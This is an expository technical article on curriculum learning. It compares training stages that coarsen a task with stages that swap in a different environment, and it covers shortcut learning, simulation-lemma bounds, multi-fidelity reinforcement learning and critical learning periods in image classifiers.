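# Curriculum stages that swap the environment and curricula that only lower its fidelity

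## Two ways to simplify a training stage, and what counts as a shortcut

Curriculum learning trains a machine-learning system in stages, usually from easier to harder, so that what it learns early helps with what comes later. The idea comes from teaching. Quick Chess, for example, is a children's game that starts with only pawns on a five-by-five board, adds the king in the next subgame, and works up to full chess. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) traces the first uses of such sequences in machine learning to the early 1990s, when researchers tried them on grammar learning and robot control.

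Designers can make a stage easier by coarsening the real task, with blurrier images or simpler physics, or by replacing it with a different, simpler environment. In a substitute environment, a learner may pick up tricks that work only there and carry them into deployment. A coarse simulator also has quirks that a learner can exploit, although coarsening looks safer because the learner at least practises the right task.

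### Tasks, policies and curricula

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting, observing the result and receiving a numerical reward. The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. For tasks whose runs end, Narvekar and colleagues write it as $(S, A, p, r, \Delta s_0, S_f)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ is the set of actions. The transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r$ gives the reward for that step. $\Delta s_0$ is the distribution of starting states, and $S_f$ is the set of states that end a run. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and training adjusts it to raise the expected total reward. Robots rarely have access to the full state, so roboticists add a sensor model that turns the state into an observation, such as a camera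 image.

The target task is the task people will use the trained system for, under the conditions they will use it in. A curriculum is a planned order of training stages leading up to the target task. Formally, it can be a branching graph of tasks, but most published curricula are simple lists. Something has to carry over from one stage to the next, which researchers call transfer. Often the policy carries over, so the network starts each stage with the weights it had at the end of the previous one. This works directly only if the two stages have the same inputs and actions. Otherwise, it requires a mapping between them, which can be written by hand or learned.

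### Coarsening a task and swapping it

A *fidelity reduction* is a stage that keeps the target's goal and rules but shows or simulates them more coarsely. An *environment swap* is a stage set in a different environment, with other rules, objects or goals. These are working labels, and the field uses "fidelity" more loosely. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (Liu, 2025) counts heuristic reward functions and generative world models (networks that produce imagined experience) as low-fidelity simulators, along with simplified physical models. *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the high- and low-fidelity environments the same states and actions but lets both transitions and rewards differ. In that usage, a stage that rewarded the agent for a different goal could count as "low-fidelity", but it is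 an environment swap under the definitions here.

Suppose a delivery robot must reach a door in an office building without touching the walls. It sees through a depth camera, which records the distance to the surface at each pixel. Its designers consider two practice stages, a coarse simulation of the same building and an existing maze game.

| | Real building | Coarse version | Stand-in maze |
|---|---|---|---|
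| Observations | Sharp depth images | Low-resolution depth images | A drawn maze, seen from above |
| Actions | Wheel speeds | Wheel speeds | One step up, down, left or right |
| Transitions | Wheels slip a little; walls stop the robot | Wheels never slip; walls stop the robot | One square per step; a step into a wall does nothing |
| Rewards | Gain for reaching the door, penalty for touching a wall | The same | Gain for reaching the exit, no penalty for walls |
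| Starting conditions | Robot and door anywhere on the floor plan | The same | Robot at the near end, exit always at the far end |

The first four rows follow a split now common in work on moving policies from simulation to reality. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic-signal control, and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) both use it. Starting conditions have their own row because curriculum designers change them often.

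In the maze, the robot can learn to head for the far end without looking for an exit. It can also learn that bumping into walls carries no penalty. The coarse version allows neither of these shortcuts, but it allows another. Its wheels never slip, so a policy can cut every corner by a centimetre without penalty, which will work badly on a polished floor. The definitions therefore don't settle which kind of simplification teaches more shortcuts.

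### Where the line blurs

Real stages often fall between the table's two columns, which are far apart only because of the example used. Habitat, a simulator, reproduced scanned buildings but by default let a robot that hit a wall slide along it, and *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) reported that agents exploited this rule. Habitat could reasonably be called either a coarse copy of the target or a different environment with one rule that the target lacks, and the choice of label doesn't affect the agent's behaviour.

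An edit can be smaller still and do more damage. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, modify Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, so that a hidden variable switches at random during play. When it is 0 the box looks yellow and pushing it into the goal earns 10 points. When it is 1, which happens three quarters of the time, the box looks blue and the same push costs 10. The right policy is to push only when the box is yellow. Now a designer simplifies the game by painting the box yellow throughout. The hidden variable goes on switching, so a push is worth on average

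$$\tfrac{1}{4}(10) + \tfrac{3}{4}(-10) = -5,$$

and the agent learns never to push. Li and colleagues ran several existing curriculum generators that built stages by fixing the colour. The resulting agents failed to learn to push the yellow box home in the target game. Stages that only moved the agent and the box closer to the goal did no such harm.

Under the definitions, painting the box is a fidelity reduction because the goal and scoring rule stay the same and the picture loses a detail. Whether such an edit is safe depends on which detail is lost. Li and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for safety. Roughly, once we know what the agent observes and does, learning that the designer made the edit must not change our predictions of the rewards that follow. Moving the starting positions meets this condition, but fixing the colour does not. Suppose the delivery robot encounters doors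 with lamps that turn red when the doors are locked. A stage that paints every lamp green but leaves the locks alone destroys the one signal the robot needs, even though it looks like a harmless simplification.

Nor do the two labels cover every way of building a stage. Narvekar, Sinapov and colleagues (2016), in *Source Task Creation for Curriculum Learning*, describe a set of methods for producing easier tasks from a target, and it is useful to see what each would do to the robot:

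- Promising initializations start the robot near the door. Only the starting states change.
- Mistake learning rewinds to some steps before a collision and lets the robot try again from there, so again only the starting states change.
- Action simplification removes actions that have often led to mistakes, such as driving at full speed.
- Subgoal methods change where a run ends and what earns reward, for instance by paying the robot for reaching a junction that lies on many good routes.
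- Task simplification turns the knobs that describe the whole domain, and can alter states, actions, transitions and rewards at once.

Starting the robot near the door neither lowers the environment's fidelity nor replaces the environment. The same is true of domain randomization, which varies a simulator's appearance or physics so that a policy cannot rely on any single setting. Task simplification includes both of our categories. In the simulated soccer of the 2016 experiments, the adjustable settings included the number of defenders and the amount of wind noise. Removing a defender swaps the environment because it changes the game, while removing the wind noise lowers fidelity because it only simplifies the physics.

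The 2020 survey sorts curricula along a spectrum, by how far the intermediate tasks may depart from the final one. Methods at one end only reorder experience from the final task. The next group alters rewards or starting and ending states but keeps the dynamics. Methods at the far end may change anything. A simplified motion model changes the transition function, so it belongs at the unrestricted end with the maze game. The spectrum shows which parts of the MDP a designer may change, but gives little indication of how severe the changes are.

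In supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples, the original formal definition leaves no room for a swap at all. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, define a curriculum as a reweighting of the target's own data. If $P(z)$ is the target distribution over examples, stage $\lambda$ draws from

$$Q_\lambda(z) \propto W_\lambda(z)\,P(z),$$

where the weights $W_\lambda$ lie between 0 and 1, never fall as training goes on, and all reach 1 at the end. The variety of examples must also grow from stage to stage. An example that cannot occur in the target can never occur in the curriculum. Even so, an easy subset can contain regularities that the full set lacks. Their first stage for a shape classifier held squares, circles and equilateral triangles, and the second held rectangles, ellipses and triangles of all proportions. "Equally wide and tall"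 is true of every square and of few rectangles. In that experiment the easy stage improved the classifier anyway.

### What a shortcut is

A shortcut is a behaviour or cue that succeeds in training for reasons that do not hold in the target task. Researchers agree on the idea more than on the mathematics; *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. A workable one for robots comes from *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025). Divide what the learner sees into factors $u$ that matter for the task and factors $v$ that do not. Shortcuts become possible when the two are not independent in training,

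$$p_{\text{train}}(u, v) \neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v),$$

and the learner has taken one if its actions depend on $v$. In the maze, $u$ is where the exit is and $v$ is which end is farthest away. They coincide in every run, so nothing in the reward pushes the learner toward one or the other.

Whether a habit counts as a shortcut depends on the target environment as well as the training stage. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Liu and David (2026) generate practice grids for a fire truck that must cross a burning forest. Every grid starts the truck in the top-left corner and puts the goal in the bottom-right. A learned preference for moving down and right still holds in the final grid, which uses the same corners. If the goal were elsewhere in deployment, the same preference would be a shortcut.

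Some shortcuts don't involve a misleading visual cue. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) warns that policies can score well in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and odd corner cases, as the corner-shaving robot does. It also lists many ways a policy can do worse in reality without having exploited anything. For example, a robot trained in a simulator that ignores the battery learns to rely on more torque than its motors deliver when the voltage sags. That robot has no shortcut, but it does have a performance gap, a difference between its expected returns in simulation and in the real world. A drop in score alone is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

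Better evidence comes from separating the cue from the task and checking which one the policy follows. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) did this with vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction. Each model was trained on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then tested with the angles swapped. The shortcut rate is the share of these swapped trials in which the robot attempts the task that was paired with the camera angle in training instead of the one in the instruction. The researchers identified the attempted task by checking which bowl the gripper was nearer to when it first closed. If the robot fumbles the correct bowl, the trial counts as a failure but not as a shortcut.

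SmolVLA, a small model, took no shortcuts. Neither did a version whose action-producing part started from random weights, but only the original had some successes at all three levels of camera difference. Other variants with the same overall design and the same data, built on different pretrained vision-language models, did follow the camera. So one network can rely on a cue in a stage that another ignores, and a result from a single architecture is weak evidence for a claim about a type of stage.

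The crossed test is easy to run with the delivery robot. An experimenter can put the door halfway along the corridor and count the runs in which the robot drives past it to the far wall.

### Slower learning and worse results

An early stage can do harm even if it teaches no shortcut. The robot may take longer to master the building than it would have without the maze, or it may level off at a lower success rate. Researchers measure the first harm by *time to threshold*, the training needed to reach a chosen score, and the second by *asymptotic performance*, the score after learning has settled.

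*Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2024) reports that two standard learning algorithms each mastered push-wall, a simulated robot-arm task, from scratch within three million steps, with success rates close to 1. When they first trained for three million steps on another task, sweep-into, both failed completely to learn push-wall in the same number of steps. The experiment measured success rates and the internal state of the networks, which don't show whether the arm kept sweeping when it should have pushed. The usual indicators that a network has lost its ability to learn were mixed, and the agents did much better on the third task in the sequence. Something about the pairing of tasks caused the failure, but it was not necessarily a shortcut.

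### Testing for persistence

A shortcut persists if the robot still uses it at deployment, which can be tested in two ways. In the zero-shot test, the robot goes straight from the simplified stage to the halfway door in the building, with no training there. This shows whether the robot learned the shortcut and carried it over. In the other test, the robot trains in the building before facing the same door. Only this test shows whether ordinary further practice removes the shortcut. The answer may depend on the amount of practice, so measuring the shortcut rate at several points is more informative than measuring it once.

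Both tests need a control learner trained only on the target, with equal compute. Suppose four in five doors in the real building are at the far end of a corridor. A robot that has never seen a maze may then learn to favour the far end too. If the maze-trained robot drives past the halfway door in 30% of runs and the control does so in 25%, the maze accounts for at most a small part of the problem.

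"Equal compute" needs careful definition. Transfer researchers distinguish *weak transfer*, which ignores time spent on earlier stages, from *strong transfer*, which counts it. The push-wall comparison measures weak transfer, since the agents that swept first had twice the total training. One of the 2016 experiments by Narvekar and colleagues measures strong transfer. They gave one Ms. Pac-Man agent 5 episodes on an easy maze and 20 on a hard one, gave another 25 on the hard one, and found that the agent with the curriculum did clearly better. For a different method, whose practice episodes were much shorter, they counted game steps, because equal numbers of episodes would have meant unequal experience. A coarse simulator raises the same difficulty. If one of its steps takes a tenth of the compute of a full-fidelity step, then for every million coarse steps in the curriculum, the control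 should get a hundred thousand extra steps on the target.

Bengio and colleagues also ran a control worth copying. Their curriculum-trained classifier had seen two datasets and the baseline only one, so they trained another classifier on both datasets mixed together from the start. It did worse than the curriculum-trained classifier, which suggests that the order mattered as well as the extra data. In a test of whether shortcuts persist, a learner trained on mixed data would help to distinguish a shortcut learned because the maze came first from one that appears whenever the data include mazes.

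Sometimes the target-only control is uninformative because it never learns anything. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (Vastola, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a minimal task in which an agent must hit a target value. When feedback is informative everywhere, learning time grows only with the logarithm of the starting distance, and a curriculum adds little. When reward comes only near the target, learning time in the simplest case grows roughly as $e^{d^2/2}/d^2$, where $d$ is the starting distance measured in target widths. Going from $d = 4$ to $d = 6$ multiplies the learning time by several thousand. If effort is also penalised, the agent may settle on doing nothing.

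A delivery robot in that position never moves, so it never drives past a door and its shortcut rate is zero. The informative comparison is therefore between the two curricula, the coarse building and the maze, with equal total compute and the same halfway door.

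## What theory says about learning from a simplified model of a task

Theorists have mostly studied a general version of the comparison between the coarse building and the maze. They take any practice model that differs from the target by a stated amount and ask how badly a policy that looks good in the model can do in the target. Their results depend on how large the model's errors are and whether those errors make an action look better or worse than it is, not on whether a designer coarsened the task or swapped it. The results also depend heavily on whether the learner gets to practise in the target afterwards.

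### How far a small error can spread

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved one of the earliest results of this kind, the simulation lemma. Their agent builds its own model of an unfamiliar task, and they needed to know how accurate the model had to be for planning. Suppose a task has $N$ states, returns are counted over $T$ steps, and the largest possible return is $G$. If every transition probability and average reward in the model is accurate to within roughly $(\varepsilon/(NTG))^2$, then every policy's return in the model is within $\varepsilon$ of its return in the task.

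Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the lemma in a form that is easier to compute with. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value, so roughly the next $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the model's largest error in the expected reward for a step, and $\epsilon_T$ its largest error in the next-state probabilities, adding up the absolute errors over all next states. Then for every policy $\pi$ and state $s$, the true value $V^\pi_s$ and the model's value $\hat V^\pi_s$ satisfy

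$$|V^\pi_s - \hat V^\pi_s| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for every step it stays in service. In the coarse building its wheels never slip, so it runs forever. In the real building, each step carries a 1% chance of a slip that strands it for good. The model's rewards are correct but 1% of its transition probability is misplaced, so $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $\epsilon_T = 0.02$. Over a short horizon, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the robot's value is 10 in the model and 9.17 in reality, which is 8% lower, and the lemma's bound on the error is 0.9. Over a longer horizon, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is 100 in the model and about 50 in reality, which is half as much, and the bound is 99.

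Lobel and Parr use a pair of two-state models like these to show that their own, tighter bound cannot be improved:

$$|V^\pi_s - \hat V^\pi_s| \le \frac{2(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T}{(1-\gamma)\,\bigl(2(1-\gamma) + \gamma\,\epsilon_T\bigr)}.$$

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that errors in rewards do less damage than errors in transitions, because only the transition term in the error bound grows with the square of the horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, misstating every reward by 0.01 changes the discounted total by at most 1, out of a possible 100.

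The lemma compares one policy in two environments, but a designer wants to know how much worse the model's best policy performs in the target than the target's own best policy. This loss is at most twice the value error, because the model's value estimates can be too high by up to that error for the first policy and too low by up to the same amount for the second.

The lemma limits how much better any policy can do in the practice environment than in the target, even a policy that training has pushed towards the model's flaws. So training in a close enough copy cannot teach a shortcut that does much worse in the target than in practice. But "close enough" is a strict condition, because $\epsilon_T$ is the error at the worst state and action. Where the Habitat simulator lets a robot slide along a wall, the model puts all its probability on the wrong next state, so $\epsilon_T$ takes its maximum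 value of 2, and even the tighter bound allows an error of nearly the whole return. One false rule therefore leaves a copy that looks faithful with no better guarantee than a game whose rules are all different. The lemma gives no guarantee for the maze, because it requires both environments to have the same states and actions.

Averaging the error over the states a robot usually visits would be less strict. The survey gives such a version of the lemma, which measures error on data from one policy and adds a term for how much the evaluated policy differs from that one. Exploiting a simulator tends to increase this term because the robot moves toward unusual states that the data rarely covered.

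### When merging states is safe

Coarsening often means treating several situations as one. A low-resolution camera merges all the scenes that look alike through it, and a grid map merges all the positions in a square. The merged model preserves the best policy if the states in each group are interchangeable. For any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group, every action $a$ and every group $G$, this requires

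$$r(s_1,a) = r(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} p(s' \mid s_2,a).$$

With one step left, each action is then worth the same in both states. With two steps left, both states lead to the same groups with the same probabilities, so the values are equal again, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. The colour of the office walls passes this test, so the robot can ignore it without loss.

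Now suppose blurred images hide the difference between carpet and polished tile. Cutting a corner earns 10 on carpet and −6 on tile, while a wide turn earns 4 on either. A robot that can see the floor cuts on carpet and swings wide on tile. If half the corners are tiled, it averages 7. A robot that can't see the floor has to choose one habit for both:

- If half the practice corners are tiled, cutting averages 2 and the wide turn 4. The robot always swings wide and gives up the gain on carpet.
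- If a tenth of the practice corners are tiled, cutting averages 8.4. The robot always cuts, and in a target where half the corners are tiled it averages 2, less than it would get by always swinging wide.

In the practice building with little tile, the robot learned a shortcut from coarsening alone. The goal, the rules and the physics were correct, and the robot lacked only the cue that separates the two cases. In the Sokoban example with the painted box, the stage hid the colour that showed when to push, and the agent learned the overcautious habit instead.

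In practice, the members of a group are rarely perfectly interchangeable. Lobel and Parr extend their bound to abstract states and actions that last several steps, and the loss again depends on the size of the mismatch. Small differences within a group are tolerable over short horizons, but a difference that reverses the best action, as the tile does, can cause a large loss at any horizon.

### A definition of fidelity that allows optimism

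The simulation lemma treats an error the same way whether it makes an action look too good or too bad. Cutler, Walsh and How (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Fidelity Simulators*, treat the two cases differently. They arrange simulators in a chain $\Sigma_1, \dots, \Sigma_D$, from the lowest-fidelity one up to the target itself, and score each against the next by comparing their optimal action values. The optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on.

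A cheap simulator may lack some variables, so the definition needs a state mapping $\rho_i$ from the states of $\Sigma_i$ to those of the better simulator $\Sigma_j$. Cutler and colleagues' simplest model of a toy car, for instance, leaves out how fast the car is rotating. Each of its states maps to every state in the better simulator that agrees on the other variables, whatever the rotation rate. The designer also supplies a tolerance $\beta_i$. The fidelity of $\Sigma_i$ to $\Sigma_j$ is then

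$$f(\Sigma_i, \Sigma_j, \rho_i, \beta_i) = \begin{cases} -\max_{s,a} \left| Q^*_{\Sigma_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{\Sigma_j}(\rho_i(s),a) \right| & \text{if } Q^*_{\Sigma_j}(\rho_i(s),a) - Q^*_{\Sigma_i}(s,a) \le \beta_i \text{ for all } s,a, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A perfect model has a fidelity of 0, and fidelity falls as the model's largest error grows. If the simpler model undervalues even one action by more than $\beta_i$, its fidelity is minus infinity and it can't be part of the chain. The published condition attaches $\rho_i$ to the simpler simulator's value, which is apparently a misprint.

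The asymmetry arises because the learner always tries the action with the highest value it can't yet rule out. If the simulator overestimates the value of cutting a corner, the robot cuts the corner in the real building, scrapes the wall and lowers its estimate, wasting a few trials. But if the simulator underestimates a good route badly enough, the robot never drives it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

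Cutler and colleagues argue that optimistic simulators are common, since manoeuvres usually work as intended in simple physics models. Coarser observations tend to make a simulator pessimistic instead. The best policy can't do better with blurred images than with sharp ones, so actions can look worse in a blurred stage than they will be in the target.

The definition also sorts earlier examples unexpectedly. The painted Sokoban stage values a push at −5, but pushing a yellow box is worth 10 in the target. The stage's fidelity is therefore minus infinity for any tolerance below 15, even though the designer only removed a detail from the picture. Habitat's sliding walls break a rule of the real world, but they mostly make collisions seem less harmful than they are, which the definition permits.

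The maze gives too high a value to bumping into walls and too low a value to a door halfway along the corridor. If $\gamma = 0.95$ and reaching the door brings a gain of 1, the step that takes a robot through a halfway door should be worth 1. In the maze, the exit would still be 20 steps further on, so the same step is worth only $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$.

### A worked example with five arms

A bandit is a task with a single state, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions, or arms, and receives a noisy reward. The optimal value of an arm is then just its average reward. Cutler and colleagues use five arms and three levels, and also try an alternative target:

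| Level | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 | Arm 4 | Arm 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Middle model | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Original target | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Changed target | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

No model underestimates the value of any arm. Even with a tolerance of zero, the middle model's fidelity is −0.2 to the original target and −0.4 to the changed one.

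The learner starts in the simplest model and sets the ceiling on every arm's value to the maximum reward, 1. It pulls whichever arm has the highest ceiling and accepts an arm's average reward as its value after 20 pulls. Once it has found the best arm at one level, it moves up a level and uses the values it has learned, plus $\beta$, as ceilings there. If an arm's reward is lower there than expected, the learner can copy the corrected value back to the level below and search again. The table gives the number of pulls at each level.

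| Target and method | Simplest | Middle | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, all levels | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Original, no simulators | – | – | 100 |
| Changed, may return to a simpler level | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Changed, may only move up | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Changed, no simulators | – | – | 100 |

In the original task, the learner uses the simple models to rule out three arms, so it needs only 40 pulls in the target instead of 100. In the changed task, both arms that look best in the middle model turn out to be poor. A learner that can only move up through the levels tests four arms in the target. One that can also go back makes 20 more pulls in the simulators and 20 fewer in the target. Both make 240 pulls across all levels, against 100 for a learner without simulators. The method therefore helps only if simulated pulls use far fewer resources than target pulls, and a comparison by total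 compute could favour training on the target alone.

Suppose, in the same example, that the middle model valued arm 1 at 0.2 when its reward in the original target is 0.8. With a tolerance of $\beta = 0$, the learner would carry a ceiling of 0.2 for arm 1 up to the target, settle on an arm with a reward of 0.6 and never find the best one. Setting $\beta = 0.6$ would fix this, but it would also raise every other ceiling by 0.6, so the learner would have to test arms 2, 3 and 4 as well. A larger tolerance therefore protects against undervaluing but makes the simulator less useful.

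So a model that rewards an impossible move can still count as usable, as long as the learner then tests the move in the target. Without that test, the learner in the changed task would take arm 1 or arm 2 from the middle model and collect 0.4 forever, when 0.6 was available.

Cutler and colleagues also tested a longer task that involves an actual shortcut. An agent must cross a grid to a goal while avoiding a puddle with large penalties. The simplest model has no puddle. The middle model has most of the puddle but leaves a gap where the real one is worst, so the best route in that model runs through the gap. Agents carried this route into the target and lost reward early on. Further learning removed the shortcut, but how quickly depended on the learning method. The method that could return to simpler models corrected the middle model and found a way around the puddle in less than half as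 many target steps as the method that could only move up. The upward-only learner took almost as long to find the best route consistently as an agent with no simulators.

### Where the guarantee stops

Cutler and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the bandit learner tries an arm in the target only if the arm is nearly optimal or if no simpler level could have ruled it out. They prove a similar result for tasks with many states, including a limit on the total number of steps. Both results require a chain of optimistic models whose tolerances the designer knows in advance. A designer who doesn't know the target's optimal values can only guess these tolerances.

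The proofs also need a learner that, for each state and action, either predicts the outcome accurately or returns "I don't know", and that returns "I don't know" only a limited number of times. When it does, the planner assigns that state and action an optimistic value, which leads the agent to explore there. Tables of counts and some linear models can meet this requirement. *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar, 2017) extends the idea to continuous spaces with a statistical model that attaches a variance to each prediction. If the variance at the simpler level is too high, the robot returns to that level to practise.

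An ordinary neural network meets neither condition. It produces a value for every input, familiar or not, and an update in one situation can change its values in others. Kearns and Singh's guarantees exclude function approximation, which includes neural networks, and assume that the agent can observe the full state. Agents that use neural networks also usually explore by adding random variation to the action their current policy selects. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this kind of exploration can fail to find a good policy in a reasonable number of trials.

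The guarantee doesn't cover zero-shot transfer because the learner never tests anything in the target. Optimism about an action's value then becomes more dangerous than pessimism, because the robot will keep taking an action it overvalues rather than just miss an opportunity.

More recent work relaxes some of these requirements but adds other assumptions. In each round, Sifaou and Simeone (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization*, choose the simulator expected to give the most information per unit of budget about which of several candidate policies is best. They prove that the average shortfall in return per unit of budget shrinks to zero as the budget grows. The proof assumes that the highest-fidelity simulator is identical to the target, and it covers a different learning algorithm from the one in their experiments. It also assumes that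 extra data from lower-fidelity simulators never makes the result worse, which rules out harmful practice stages by assumption.

Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest training policies to explore the simulator and using them to gather data in the target, instead of transferring the simulator's best policy. In their analysis, the simulator and the target share states, actions and rewards, and differ only in their transitions. They show that transferring the best policy directly can't efficiently reduce the loss below the order of that mismatch. Exploration policies can do better because reaching an object and disturbing it takes less precision than completing the task. The learner can use the data they gather to find a nearly optimal policy for the target, under conditions that include being able to reach every relevant kind of situation in the simulator. In a trial with a real robot arm pushing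 a puck, this approach solved the task in all six runs, and standard transfer in none.

### Mixing coarse and target data in every update

A curriculum uses the coarse model first and the target later, while multi-fidelity policy gradients use both at every step. Policy-gradient methods use sample runs to estimate how to change a network's parameters to raise its expected return. This estimate is very noisy when there are only a few runs in the target. Liu uses the coarse simulator to reduce the noise without changing the estimate's average.

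The tool is a control variate, a standard device in statistics. Let $X^h$ be the quantity that a target run contributes to the estimate, before taking the gradient, and let $X^l$ be the same quantity from a paired run in the coarse simulator. The paired run starts in the same state and uses the same random numbers to pick actions. Many more coarse runs give the coarse average, $\mu^l$. The corrected quantity is

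$$Z = X^h + c\,(X^l - \mu^l).$$

Suppose the target run gives 12, its coarse twin gives 30, and the coarse average is 25. The twin did better than usual, which suggests that the starting position or the random actions were lucky. With $c = -0.8$, the correction lowers the target's figure to $12 - 0.8 \times 5 = 8$. If a flaw in the simulator inflated every coarse figure by 1,000, the difference between the twin and the average would still be 5, so the corrected figure would still be 8.

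The correction averages to zero because the expected value of $X^l$ is $\mu^l$, so for any fixed $c$, $Z$ has the same expected value as $X^h$, however wrong the simulator is. The best choice of $c$ reduces the variance to $(1-\rho^2)$ times its original value, where $\rho$ is the correlation between paired runs (unrelated to the state mapping). A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.2 removes only 4%. Liu proves that training converges to a policy at which the target's own gradient is zero. This rules out a policy that suits only the simulator, but the gradient can also be zero at a policy that is better only than similar policies, and a shortcut could persist there.

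Liu's most extreme test reversed the sign of the reward in the coarse version of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward. Agents trained only in the coarse version learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. Agents trained only on the scarce target data made limited progress, and agents trained on both did substantially better than either. The reversed reward is informative because it is strongly and predictably related to the true one. If the two environments differed only in the sign of the reward, each coarse figure would be the negative of the matching target figure. The best $c$ would then be 1, and $Z$ would reduce to $-\mu^l$, which gives precisely the average that the target runs could only estimate roughly.

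Reversing the goal is about as extreme as an environment swap can be. Agents that trained directly on the reversed task performed very badly, but those that used it as a control variate benefited, so the harm depended on how the data was used in training as well as on the environment. The experiment measured returns but did not test for particular shortcuts.

In Liu's tests with altered gravity and friction, the mixed method improved significantly on target-only training in all eight settings where the coarse data were neutral or helpful and the physics differed mildly or moderately. Some rival methods gained more when the coarse data transferred well but lost much more when the data didn't. Across the 15 main settings, the final return fell below half the target-only level five times with coarse data alone and once with the mixed method.

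The 2026 follow-up, *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, adapts the method to proximal policy optimization, a more widely used training algorithm. This version repeatedly resets the coarse run to match the target run, because paired runs drift apart over time and become less correlated. The coarse runs that supply the average are not reset in the same way, so the two sets can have different averages. The correction may then not average to zero, which the paper acknowledges can bias the estimate. A badly chosen $c$ can also add noise, and in versions without safeguards the variance sometimes rose more than a thousandfold. The full method drops the correction whenever the correlation is too uncertain or the variance fails to fall.

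The follow-up also tested the method on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube, starting from a policy trained in simulation. That policy succeeded in 40% of real attempts. After further training with four real episodes per update, the mixed method reached 91.7% and training on real data alone reached 55%. As the mixed method's policies improved on the real arm, they became less successful in the simulator. The researchers interpreted this as adaptation to the hardware, which would mean the policies were losing behaviors that had worked only in simulation.

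## Image classifiers trained first on blurred, flipped or relabelled pictures

Most of those guarantees exclude ordinary neural networks, so researchers have to find out by experiment how a coarse first stage affects these networks. Image classifiers are convenient for this because an experimenter can blur the training pictures, turn them upside down or change their labels, then switch to the real ones and measure the final error. The best-known experiments of this kind count against the idea that lowering the resolution is the safe choice. An early stage of blurred pictures did lasting damage, while an early stage of upside-down or relabelled ones did almost none.

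### Critical learning periods

If a child's cataract goes untreated for too long, surgery may no longer restore normal sight in that eye. Biologists call the window in which such a deficit does permanent harm a critical period. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, asked whether artificial networks have one too. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships:

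1. They shrank every 32×32 training picture to 8×8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail.
2. They trained a convolutional network on the blurred pictures for a chosen number of epochs, or passes through the training set.
3. They trained it for another 160 epochs on the original pictures and measured its final accuracy.

The control network skipped the blurred stage, so every network trained on sharp pictures for the same 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond about 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rose steeply, to as much as three times the control's, even though those networks had more training in total.

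In a second experiment, Achille and colleagues blurred the pictures for only 40 epochs but varied when the blur began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still climbing fast. It did little or no harm when it began after accuracy had levelled off.

They then tried other first stages:

| First stage | What differs from the target | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|
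| Blurred pictures | Fine detail is missing | Up to three times the error |
| Upside-down pictures | Orientation | Almost none |
| Permuted labels | The classes trade names | Almost none |
| Random noise in place of pictures | Everything except the list of labels | Some, but less than blur |

Blurring is a fidelity reduction, because the objects and the right answers stay the same. Permuting the labels is an environment swap, because a network that calls every cat a ship can be always right in the first stage and always wrong in the target. Noise replaces the pictures altogether, so the network can only memorise which pattern goes with which label. Training first on blurred pictures does more harm than training first on noise, although a blurred cat surely has more in common with a sharp cat than random static does. Achille and colleagues explain that the network learns nothing about photographs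 from noise, but learns from blur that photographs have no fine structure, which is false.

The effect appeared both in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits and, more sharply, in ResNet-18, a widely used image network. It also grew with the number of layers.

### Why the damage might last

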